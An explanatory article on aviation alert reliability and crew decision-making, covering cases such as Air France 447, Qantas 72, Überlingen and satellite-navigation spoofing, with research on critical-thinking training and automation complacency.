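Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The displayed speed fell from about 275 to 60 knots, and the autopilot disconnected. Two copilots were at the controls of the Airbus A330 while the captain rested. Within 11 seconds, one of them correctly said that they had lost the speed readings.

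The crew did not then use the procedure for unreliable airspeed. A series of messages appeared on the screen about the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not about its cause. Meanwhile the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed.

The stall warning sounded briefly twice when the autopilot disconnected. It started again 46 seconds later and continued for 54 seconds, during which the pilot flying kept pulling back, although the correct response was to lower the nose. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew either thought the warnings were false or took the shaking of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast. Nobody can now establish which explanation is right, and the two pilots may have understood the situation differently.

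The warning then stopped because the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. At such low speeds, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as unreliable and could not give a stall warning without them. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The captain returned to the cockpit at about the time the warning stopped. Some 35 seconds later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The measured speeds became valid again, and the warning came back.

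The warning was now silent while the aircraft was deeply stalled and sounded when the pilot began to correct the stall, so to the crew it meant the opposite of what it should have. The investigators thought that these stops and starts had helped to confuse the captain. The guidance bars on the flight displays also disappeared and reappeared, which may have made them seem trustworthy when they were visible and encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

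The 60-knot rule was there partly to prevent false alerts, because the vanes need enough airflow to give a valid reading, but it produced a missed warning in a condition far outside normal flight. The crew could not tell "no stall" from "no valid measurement" because the warning was silent in both cases.

In earlier cases of lost airspeed at cruising altitude, other crews also tended to treat brief stall warnings as spurious. At that altitude, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the warning, so turbulence can briefly set off the warning without a stall. Air France 447's crew got two of these short warnings before the long one.

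### False warnings that a crew judged correctly

Eight months earlier, the crew of another A330 had also received false data, and they landed safely. Qantas 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth in October 2008 when one of its three air-data units began sending wrong values, including brief spikes in the angle of attack. The pilots received repeated warnings that the aircraft was stalling and that it was flying too fast. The two warnings together made little sense in level cruise, and the other instruments showed normal flight. The pilots concluded that the warnings were false and flew by hand.

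The aircraft was still in danger even though the crew judged the warnings correctly. The flight-control computers treated some of the spikes as valid and twice pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people, before the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia. As with Lion Air 610, the false data reached a system that could act on them without the pilots.

The crew had two advantages over the pilots of Air France 447. Their warnings contradicted each other, which was itself evidence of a fault, and the aircraft was flying normally most of the time, so they could compare the warnings with good instruments.

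### False terrain warnings from satellite-navigation interference

Interference with satellite navigation is probably the clearest current case of crews learning to distrust a vital alert. On many airliners, the position and height that TAWS uses depend partly on satellite signals. Jamming drowns out those signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates a false position, height or time. If the false position is in the mountains, or the false height is close to the ground, TAWS may sound a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is in level cruise.

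Such interference has become common around the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and both EASA and the FAA have warned operators about its effects on terrain warnings. Corrupted data can stay in an aircraft's systems after the aircraft leaves the area, so a false warning may come when the crew no longer expects one.

Interference makes the evidence behind an alert worse, and changing the alert threshold cannot fix that. Suppose an aircraft on some route comes dangerously close to terrain once in a million flights, and spoofing causes a false warning on one flight in 100. Only about 1 warning in 10,000 would then be true. Pilots also can't rely as much on the absence of a warning, because a false position over the sea could suppress a real warning.

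At 35,000 feet a crew can safely conclude that a terrain warning is false, since no mountain is that high. But dismissing warnings can become a habit, which is dangerous on a night approach among hills, where the warning may be real. In the drone experiment, a few false alerts and a briefing to expect more slowed pilots' responses. Pilots may be able to distinguish the two situations, since a false warning at high altitude is so easy to recognise, but a tired crew whose position data has been unreliable for hours will find it harder.

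Switching off the forward-looking function stops its false warnings, but also its true ones. The Superjet's manual recommended switching it off before take-off or landing at airports known to cause false alerts. If interference is causing the false warnings, the crew also has to judge when the position data is reliable again and remember to switch the function back on.

### What accident reports leave out

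Readers of an accident report know how the flight ended, which makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. The Superjet's captain seems reckless because the aircraft hit a mountain. If the database had been wrong, as he suspected, the same decision would have ended in a routine landing. A decision should be judged by what the crew could have known at the time. By that standard, the captain's doubt was understandable, but he should have resolved it before switching off the warning.

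Accidents also can't show how often crews make a particular mistake. If pilots dismissed 1,000 terrain warnings in a year and were right about 999, investigators would study the one that ended in a crash, and the rest might leave no trace. Accident reports don't count the times a pilot noticed a wrong output and ignored it, and crews have little reason to report an error that took a few seconds to deal with. A missed warning is even less likely to reach a database, because a crew that handled the danger in time may not know that a warning should have sounded.

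The crew of the flight before Lion Air 610 survived a fault that killed 189 people on the next flight, but they did not report it fully. A full account could have kept the aircraft on the ground. Investigators did have records of earlier stall warnings on other airliners, so they could tell that Air France 447's crew had reacted much as other crews did.

Official reports can be disputed too. COPAC's *Revisión Independiente* (2017), a review by the Spanish professional pilots' association, accuses the Spanair investigators of a lack of rigour and of gaps in their knowledge, especially about flight operations. It did not assess their conclusions and safety recommendations because it said errors in the earlier chapters had distorted them. A pilots' association has an interest in how much blame falls on a crew. The dispute matters more for the explanation of why two careful pilots missed the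 flaps, which rests on judgement, than for the sequence of events, which rests largely on recordings.

Recorders capture what pilots said and did, but investigators have to infer what they were thinking. Seven seconds before the Superjet hit the ridge, its captain pulled the nose up by about five degrees. This could have been the start of an escape maneuver, but it came without the extra power an escape needs, and the NTSC could not determine why he pulled up.

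### What carries over to learned systems

Several of these failures would happen the same way with a neural network. A network that relied on a faulty vane would receive the same wrong angle as MCAS did, and two networks that shared the vane could give the same wrong answer. A camera-based traffic detector may give no alert because there is no traffic or because it has stopped working, and the pilot needs to know which. Adding a monitor to reject doubtful images could repeat the problem with the 60-knot rule, because the monitor may suppress alerts in the unusual conditions where the pilot needs them.

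The crews' difficulties would also arise with AI systems, because they came from beliefs and workload more than from the type of software. A captain who is sure that the land is flat can dismiss a terrain warning from a machine-learning system as easily as one from a rule-based system. He might be quicker to dismiss it if he has heard that neural networks make strange mistakes.

Finding the cause afterwards would be harder with a camera-based network. The Superjet's recorder stored 471 measurements, and investigators could load the flight and the same terrain database into a simulator and see that the warning was correct. They could replay a fixed network too, but they would need the camera's video, which an ordinary flight data recorder does not store. Even with the video, a replay would show what the network did but not why.

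The fixes would also differ. Boeing could rewrite the condition that triggered MCAS and state exactly when the new version would activate. If a neural network misread a certain kind of cloud, its developers would have to add examples, retrain it and test it again, and the retrained network might fail on an image the old one had classified correctly.

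## How can a crew question an alert or a recommendation in the time it has?

A crew can question an output only for as long as waiting is safe. TCAS commands a climb or descent less than a minute before the closest approach, and the Superjet's captain had at most 24 seconds in which a climb would have cleared the ridge. A system fault usually leaves several minutes, and a diversion may leave half an hour or more. Crews therefore normally obey a TCAS command or a "pull up" first and question it afterwards. They usually have time to check a fault message before doing anything they can't undo, and to examine a recommended airport.

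### Why crews obey a TCAS command first

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone and noticed the conflict too late. Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) gives the sequence in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

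| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb just as the crew begins to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew obeys about two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" |
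| 13 | | The crew reports the TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | "Increase climb" | |

All 71 people died. On the Tupolev, a copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was "climb". The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second instruction interrupted them.

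The crew's trust in the controller was understandable. Their flight manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, and the international guidance of the time left pilots free to use their own judgement. But the controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and he did not know what TCAS had commanded. He told the crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already descended to about 35,600, and that it was on their right when it was on their left.

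The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but BFU concluded that neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height and path by sight at night well enough to choose a manoeuvre. A pilot in that position has no better basis for a decision than TCAS, and consulting the controller or other instruments uses up the time needed for the manoeuvre.

Obedience also matters regardless of how often TCAS is right, because the units in the two aircraft coordinate their commands. In this case, the commands were for one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed and died because the other crew did not. TCAS could reverse its commands only if, among other conditions, the aircraft that had started higher was more than 100 feet below the other. That never happened because the two aircraft descended almost together. A later version of TCAS can reverse its commands in such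 cases.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has since made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command at once, even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A stall, windshear or ground-proximity warning takes priority over a TCAS command. Pilots who see an aircraft outside must still comply, because it may not be the one that triggered the command. They must also follow a nuisance command to stop climbing when they were about to level off anyway, since doing so has little downside.

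Airlines generally require an equally prompt response to a TAWS "pull up". Many allow an exception in daylight and clear air, when the pilots can see for certain that no terrain or obstacle is a danger. The Superjet was probably in cloud, so this exception would not have applied to its captain. Operators may need another exception for the false terrain warnings caused at cruising altitude by interference with satellite navigation signals.

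### When is a doubtful alert worth acting on?

A crew can weigh an alert much as a designer sets an alert threshold, by comparing the expected costs of responding and not responding. If P is the probability that the alert is true, C_F the cost of a needless response and C_M the cost of ignoring a real danger, responding is the better choice when

P > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Unlike the designer, the pilot may also have evidence that the system lacks.

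Suppose an alert has a positive predictive value of 1%. If ignoring a real danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless response, the crew should respond whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%, so it should respond to this alert. If ignoring the danger would do only 20 times as much harm, the threshold is 4.8%, and the alert alone does not justify a response. But suppose the crew also notices an independent cue that is ten times as likely when the danger is real. The odds of danger rise from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. This is above the 4.8% threshold, so the crew should respond, even though about ten out of eleven alerts with such a cue would still be false.

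The same figures show when it is worth checking before acting. Suppose the cue appears in 90% of real dangers and 9% of false alerts. The table gives the expected loss under three policies, counting one needless response as a loss of 1.

| | Ignoring a real danger costs 1,000 | Ignoring a real danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond at once | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ignore the alert | 10 | 0.20 |
| Check, and respond only if the cue appears | 1.09 | 0.11 |

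With the higher stakes, checking first is worse than responding at once, even if the check takes no time. If the cue is absent, the probability of danger falls to 0.11%, which is just above the threshold, so the crew should respond whatever the check shows. With the lower stakes, the check nearly halves the expected loss if it is quick enough. This supports obeying some warnings before checking them. When a miss would be catastrophic and responding does little harm, few checks available in a cockpit are strong enough to justify doing nothing.

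Nobody can do this arithmetic during an emergency, and the true probabilities and harms are rarely known. An operator can work through rough figures beforehand and turn the result into a procedure. The crew can also look for a response that does little harm if the alert is false and leaves other options available. If pilots doubt a terrain caution, for example, they can stop descending while they check.

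The calculation also assumes that the cue is independent, and a second warning from the same faulty vane would not be. The cue must also be less likely to appear when the alert or diagnosis is wrong than when it is right. In the Kegworth accident of 1989, the crew of a Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine. *Examining flight time, cognitive reflection, workload, stress and metacognition on decision making* (Mohan, Simonovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the accident as an example of an expert decision that fails because the crew has misjudged the situation. The vibration and smoke had eased when the pilots throttled back the healthy engine, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis. The vibration gauge for the other engine was a better test. Crews usually have time for such a test when an engine fails, and airlines commonly require both pilots to confirm the lever before moving it.

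### How experienced people question a first impression

Military officers face a similar problem when an unidentified aircraft approaches their ship. In 1987 the USS Stark missed a threat when it failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 of the ship's crew. A year later the USS Vincennes made the opposite error, a false positive, when it shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

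*Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) describes how people under time pressure use their experience while still coping with uncertainty. They first recognise a likely explanation, then look for weaknesses in it. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) presents a training course developed from this account and based partly on interviews with naval officers about real incidents.

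A conclusion can be weak in three ways. Evidence may be missing, some evidence may conflict with the conclusion, or the conclusion may depend on an assumption that nobody has examined. To find hidden assumptions, trainees imagine that an infallible crystal ball has told them their conclusion is wrong. They have to explain how that could be so, given everything they have observed. The crystal ball then rejects their explanation, and they have to find another.

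An aircraft once appeared on radar close to an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra, flew towards it, did not answer the radio, and then began to circle. The officer on watch suspected an attack and thought the aircraft had stopped approaching because its radar had failed. The captain thought it was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, badly flying the triangular pattern that identified returning aircraft. Both explanations required broken equipment, but it was hard to believe that an attacker without radar would circle in plain view. The captain correctly judged the aircraft friendly, but kept his weapons ready in case he was wrong.

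Cohen and colleagues also teach a "quick test" for deciding whether to think further. Further thought is worthwhile only if the delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences and the situation is unusual. Otherwise the officer should probably act immediately. A TCAS command doesn't allow for the delay, but an unexpected diversion usually meets all three conditions.

Experienced officers were also better at working out how much time they had. Less experienced officers tended to stop thinking as soon as they came within the textbook range of the other side's weapons. Experienced officers asked how close this opponent had come in the past before firing, and what it would have to do before firing this time. A pilot can similarly calculate how long the crew can wait and still reach another airport, instead of deciding early because an alert feels urgent.

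### Six steps for questioning an output

A crew can turn these ideas into six steps.

1. **State what the output claims.** "This is the best airport" is hard to check, but "we can stop on this runway with this fault" is not.
2. **Set a time to decide.** Base it on fuel, weather or the state of the aircraft, and agree what to do if the doubt remains.
3. **Ask which sensor or data the claim rests on.** Find out how old the data are and whether they still apply.
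4. **Find a source that does not share them.** Two displays that use the same weather report count as one source.
5. **Ask what else should be visible if the claim were true.** A failing engine, for instance, should usually affect more than one of its own gauges.
6. **Form a rival explanation.** Suppose the output is wrong, and explain how the system could still have produced it.

The third step gives only part of the answer when the system uses a neural network. A pilot may know that a traffic alert came from the camera but can't find out why the network classified a shape as an aircraft, so an independent source matters more. The steps also start from an alert or recommendation, so they can't help a crew notice a danger that nobody has reported.

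FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check) covers the whole decision, and the six steps fit inside it. Most of them test the facts, and the rival explanation helps to identify the risks. Because an adviser starts with rated options, the crew has to establish the facts for itself. In the final check, the crew allows for the possibility that its decision was wrong, as the captain did when he kept his weapons ready.

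### Questioning a diversion recommendation

In an invented case, an airliner loses a hydraulic system, which weakens its brakes, so it needs a longer runway. At 14:10, the adviser ranks airport A first, 25 minutes away, with a green runway icon. Airport B is second, 40 minutes away, with a much longer runway. The adviser has correctly calculated that the aircraft needs 2,200 metres on a dry runway, and A has 2,500. But the adviser's weather report for A is 50 minutes old, and a heavy shower has crossed the airport since then.

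The captain, who is flying, starts with the facts and says, "Leave the list for a moment. What do we need?" The first officer, who is monitoring, answers, "A long runway and not much crosswind. We have to choose by 14:20 to reach B with our reserve fuel." The captain then turns the recommendation into a claim they can test: "So the claim is that we can stop at A with these brakes. What is that based on?"

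The first officer opens the page behind the icon. "It used a dry runway, and the weather report is from 13:20." Another weather app might well show the same report, so the captain asks for a different source: "See if the tower can tell us what the runway is like now." While the first officer makes the call, the captain looks at the weather radar. "I doubt it's still dry with that shower right beside the field."

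Before the reply comes, the captain asks for a rival explanation: "Suppose A is the wrong choice. What have we missed?" The first officer suggests, "The runway's wet, or everyone else is diverting there." The tower reports that the runway is wet after heavy rain. The first officer recalculates the landing distance and says, "We need 2,700 metres and A has only 2,500. I recommend B." The captain agrees, but adds, "Get B's latest wind before we commit. If it's outside our limits, we'll reconsider before 14:20."

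To question the recommendation, the crew needed to see the age of the report and the assumed state of the runway, and to have someone at the airport to ask. They did not have to understand how the adviser combined its ratings. If the tower had reported a dry runway, they would have had a better reason to accept A. The captain also asked for the first officer's view before giving his own, so the first officer was less likely to agree out of deference.

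A crew could go wrong by following the steps mechanically. If the first officer had asked the tower only whether the airport was open, the question would have gone to an independent source but would not have tested the claim about the runway.

### Does critical-thinking training help?

Cohen and colleagues tested their course in two trials. In the first, 40 naval officers received 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem-solving and discussed challenges in their jobs. The second trial had no untrained group and compared the performance of 35 officers from several services before and after two training sessions of two hours each.

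The officers took charge of a ship's defence in a simulator and had to judge what unidentified aircraft and vessels intended. Each scenario stopped three times for the officers to answer written questions. The researchers counted the evidence and explanations in the answers and compared each officer's judgement with that of the retired naval officer who had designed the scenarios.

| | First trial: untrained / trained | Second trial: before / after |
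|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence noticed, per pause | 0.9 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Explanations for conflicting evidence, per pause | 0.40 / 0.68 (could be chance) | 2.57 / 3.25 |
| Alternative assessments, per pause | 3.3 / 3.6 (could be chance) | 2.7 / 3.8 |
| Agreed with the expert, in one scenario | 43% / 77% | 60% / 81% |
| Agreed with the expert, in the other scenario | No change | No change |

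The course clearly taught officers to look for conflicting evidence. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, because accuracy improved in only one scenario in each trial. In the second trial, the improvement was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses, and some of it may have come from practice with the simulator. Accuracy was also judged against one person's opinion. In the first trial, accuracy improved in a scenario where an approaching track might have been on a rescue mission or using a rescue mission as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more likely than trained officers to see the track as hostile, so in this case the training reduced false positives.

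For pilots, the main limitation is that the simulation stopped while the officers answered. The trials show that people can learn to question an assessment when prompted and given time, but not whether they will do it unprompted while a situation develops, or how many seconds it would take.

*The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* (Helsdingen, Bosch and colleagues, 2010) reports two field studies with a stronger comparison. All participants practised on the same kind of scenarios, but only half were taught critical thinking. In the second study, which used a realistic training environment, the teaching improved both the participants' decisions and how they made them when they faced problems they had not practised. Crews would need this kind of benefit because no course can cover every error a system might make.

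The timing of the questions may matter too. *The Effects of Practice Schedule and Critical Thinking Prompts on Learning* (Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merriënboer, 2011) found that prompts to think critically helped people with new problems when the prompts came after each task and the tasks came in random order. When similar tasks were grouped together, prompts before the task helped a little. This favours mixed scenarios followed by a debriefing, though the experiment concerned complex judgement tasks in general rather than flying.

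### Do more reflective pilots decide better?

The study by Mohan and colleagues is closer to airline flying, but they did not test any training. They gave 104 airline pilots a seven-question test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to resist an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In one question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

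The pilots, who averaged about 10,800 flying hours, flew two emergencies near Bogotá in a full-motion simulator. In one they lost some of their instruments, and in the other an engine failed. They had to decide whether to continue to Miami, divert or return. Examiners from the airline graded their decisions.

Pilots with higher reflection scores tended to get better grades, but the correlation was only 0.26, almost the same as the correlation between grades and flying hours (0.25). More flying hours were linked to better decisions mainly among pilots who scored low on reflection, so experience may make up for a less reflective style.

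Mohan and colleagues state that their five predictors together explained 56% of the variation in decisions, but their table shows 27%. They seem to have added the results of three successive models (6%, 23% and 27%), each of which already included the one before. Adding cognitive reflection raised the explained share modestly, from 23% to 27%.

The study can't show that teaching pilots to reflect would improve their decisions, and all of its pilots came from one airline. They flew in pairs, so the grades of two pilots in the same crew are not fully independent. Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking is closer to what Cohen and colleagues teach, but pilots' scores on a questionnaire about this skill had almost no correlation with their grades (0.01). That may be because the questionnaire measures the skill poorly, since people are not always good judges of their own thinking.

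### Do experts need to deliberate?

One objection is that a list of questions suits beginners but would slow an expert down. According to research by the psychologist Gary Klein and others, experienced people under time pressure usually recognise the situation and take the first workable action that occurs to them. Mohan and colleagues give the 2009 landing on the Hudson River as a successful example.

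Cohen and colleagues put recognition first, and it may be enough in routine situations. But people develop reliable intuition only when similar situations recur and they find out whether they were right. A pilot may fly for years without hearing a true terrain warning, and so has little chance to learn to tell true warnings from false ones.

The feedback pilots do get can mislead them. The Psychologist describes experiments by Walmsley and Gilbey in which pilots judged other pilots' decisions to fly. They rated the same decision much more harshly when the flight ended in a crash than when it went well, even though the information available before the flight was identical. Expert pilots did no better than the others. A captain who dismisses a true terrain warning and happens to miss the hill may likewise conclude that he was right.

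There is also some evidence that pilots deliberate successfully when they have time. Clint Balog studied eight long, extreme in-flight emergencies, and according to Embry-Riddle's *Understanding Pilot Decision-Making During Emergencies*, the pilots worked through them methodically and with discipline. But all eight ended well, and without a comparison with emergencies that ended badly, nobody can tell whether the pilots' approach was the reason.

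The objection that doubt takes time is harder to answer, because the trials of critical-thinking training did not measure the delay. Officers were no less confident in their assessments after the training than before, which gives some reassurance that doubt need not make people indecisive. Crews can do much of the thinking early, like the pilots in the diversion experiment who had picked an airport before the medical emergency began.

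In the most urgent cases, crews can act on an alert before they have resolved their doubts about it. If the Superjet's captain had climbed at the first warning, he could have considered afterwards whether the terrain database was wrong.

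## What training helps pilots notice a system's errors?

A crew can question an alert or recommendation it receives, but to catch a missed warning, someone has to check the instruments unprompted, notice that a reading is wrong, and realize that the system should have warned them. It is hard to keep checking this way when the system nearly always works. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a system less closely than its errors warrant.

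"Complacency" was once used as a criticism, and it still sounds like one. According to *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), the coding manual for NASA's pilot incident reports described complacency as self-satisfaction resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Experimenters have since measured what people look at and what they miss, and workload and the system's recent behaviour seem to affect complacency more than a person's character does.

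### How steady reliability hides failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a desktop simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. For some participants, the routine caught the same share of faults throughout. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring for faults was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and equally well with either routine.

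The 1992 report describes the same design in more detail. It had 24 adult participants, and sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the routine detected a fault, a red light came on and the routine fixed it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. Parasuraman and colleagues had told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but had also warned them that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

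The group with the steady routine and the group with the varying routine did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the eleven blocks that followed. Participants with the varying routine were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the steady group's detection rate stayed low. The experimenters shut the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the steady group improved but still caught fewer faults than the varying group.

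The steady routine missed two faults in 16 for half of its group and seven in 16 for the other half, yet both halves were about equally poor at noticing its failures. Regular misses alone were therefore not enough to keep people watching. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a system early and stop revising it if the system's behaviour never changes. They also think the problem could persist at reliabilities of 99% or more, though they did not test any that high.

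A cockpit system that has worked for years is highly consistent, and no airline would make it less reliable to keep crews alert, but an airline can vary what crews encounter in the simulator. The single-task result also suggests that a pilot whose only task is to watch one gauge will probably watch it well, so instructors can learn little from such an exercise about how well the pilot would monitor the gauge during a busy approach.

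### Monitoring as a set of actions

Instructors can teach monitoring more easily as three actions, because telling a pilot to "monitor carefully" doesn't specify any action. The pilot predicts what an instrument should read, looks at the raw data (the reading itself, not a system's conclusion from it) at a moment chosen in advance, and calls out any difference.

Suppose an airliner is descending towards a runway at the usual angle of three degrees. It loses about 320 feet per nautical mile, so ten miles out it should be about 3,200 feet above the runway. The pilot monitoring works this out before the ten-mile point. When the aircraft gets there, the altimeter shows that it is only 2,500 feet above the runway, about 700 feet too low, yet TAWS has not given an alert.

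Endsley's three levels of situational awareness each supply a check here:

- **Perception:** What is the height? It is 2,500 feet above the runway.
- **Comprehension:** What does that mean? The aircraft is 700 feet below its path.
- **Projection:** What happens next? If it keeps descending at three degrees over flat ground, it will reach the surface about two miles short of the runway.

"Seven hundred low" is a better call than "looks a bit low" because the pilot flying can check the number and has to answer it. The level at which a crew gets stuck is also informative. A pilot who can read the height but can't say what it should be can no longer notice a missed warning.

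Comparing a reading with a prediction fails when both share the same error. If both pilots have set the wrong air pressure on their altimeters, the displayed altitude can match the prediction exactly while the aircraft flies dangerously low. The radio altimeter does not use that setting, so a planned check of it can reveal the mistake if the pilots account for the terrain below.

A pilot who predicts a value may then "see" that number whatever the instrument shows. The Spanair first officer said "eleven" for the flaps when they were at zero. To guard against this, one pilot can predict the value and the other can read it out before hearing the prediction. This precaution is based more on common sense than on research, and a busy crew may not have time for it.

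How often should a crew look? As a rough model, suppose it checks a reading every T minutes, a fault can begin at any moment, and each check has the same chance s of revealing it. The first check comes after T/2 minutes on average. The crew then needs on average 1/s − 1 further checks, each T minutes apart, so the average delay is

T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

If a pilot checks the fuel every 30 minutes and has an 80% chance of noticing a leak each time, the average delay in noticing it is 22.5 minutes. With the same chance of noticing a height error and a check every 50 seconds on the approach, the average delay is about 38 seconds. A 20-minute delay is often acceptable for a slow leak but not for a descent towards a hill, so faster dangers need more frequent checks. These estimates are optimistic because they treat each check as a fresh chance, and a pilot who has misread a gauge once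 may well misread it the same way again.

### Meeting errors and being told of them

Telling people that a system can fail is easy but often achieves little. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared it directly with letting people experience failures. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check for themselves by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could record exactly what each student had looked at.

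All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they could not overlook the misses. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly in training.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The table's counts of missed faults were calculated from the reported percentages, which leave out a few students.

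| | Met misses in training | Only told about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 2 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 2 of 11 | 2 of 9 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The difference at the first miss is very large, even for such small groups. It had disappeared by the second miss, apparently because the first had taught the other students what the warning had not. On a real flight, the first miss could be fatal, or the crew might not notice it and so learn nothing from it unless someone pointed it out. An instructor can do that in a simulator.

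The benefit did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. Students who had practiced with missed faults watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students and accepted the wrong one just as often. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same group in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Participants later checked its diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs.

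Distrust sometimes spreads beyond what caused it. In the gauge experiment with students, false alerts also seemed to make people rely less on the absence of an alert, and Bahner and colleagues mention earlier work in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another. An airline could not assume that distrust would either spread or stay contained, so it would have to test each kind of error separately.

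In a larger experiment with the same simulation, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*) studied wrong diagnoses. They had 88 engineering students work with the aid for either half an hour or two hours. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. It was then right five or twenty times in a row before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end.

Nine of the 44 students who had met no earlier error accepted the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Only eleven students accepted it in all, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The number of correct diagnoses between the earlier error and the final one made no significant difference.

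Reichenbach and colleagues also tracked trust and checking over the two-hour sessions. One wrong diagnosis at the start caused trust to drop sharply, and it recovered slowly. Students who had met the early error looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and kept this up to the end even as their trust returned. They did not take significantly longer to check. This is encouraging for training because pilots could regain confidence in a good system and still keep checking it.

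Of the eleven who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at every necessary reading. Four had looked at them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The remaining one knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway and could not clearly explain why. An instructor who records only where pilots look would count the last five as having checked. Asking pilots to say the value aloud should expose some of these cases, provided they read it from the display rather than recite it from memory.

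About three-quarters of students accepted a wrong diagnosis in the first of these experiments, but only a fifth of the unprepared students did in the second. The difference may be partly due to skill, since Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. A person who can't do the job alone has little to compare the aid's answer with, however suspicious they are. If so, training should include practice without the aid as well as practice with a faulty one.

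The training reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Two of the students who had encountered a wrong diagnosis still accepted the next one, and two of those who had encountered missed faults still overlooked another. This mostly resolves the apparent conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Instructions have also had mixed results. Explaining the two kinds of error helped Skitka's students more than ordering them to verify the aid.

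The largest doubt is whether the Berlin results apply to airline pilots. Everyone in those experiments was a student who had learned the task days before and was tested within hours of the training. Airline pilots return to the simulator only every few months. The experiments did not test whether one memorable error in training would still affect pilots' checking after that long, and after hundreds of flights on which the system was right.

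### Do varied and unpredictable scenarios help?

Pilots often know what will happen in a simulator session. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, notes that training can be too predictable, with little variation and a focus on predetermined responses. A pilot can then do well by remembering the syllabus and may never have to work out what has gone wrong.

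In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of practising how to handle aircraft control problems. One group of ten pilots had varied and unpredictable practice, while a comparison group had predictable practice. The simulated aircraft was largely unfamiliar to the pilots, so that earlier experience would help less. Landman and colleagues conclude that the varied training transferred better to unexpected situations.

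The training was probably brief. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* describes a very similar experiment, perhaps the same one, with 21 airline pilots in two groups. Each group's training included only half an hour of flying, which an airline could fit into an existing session.

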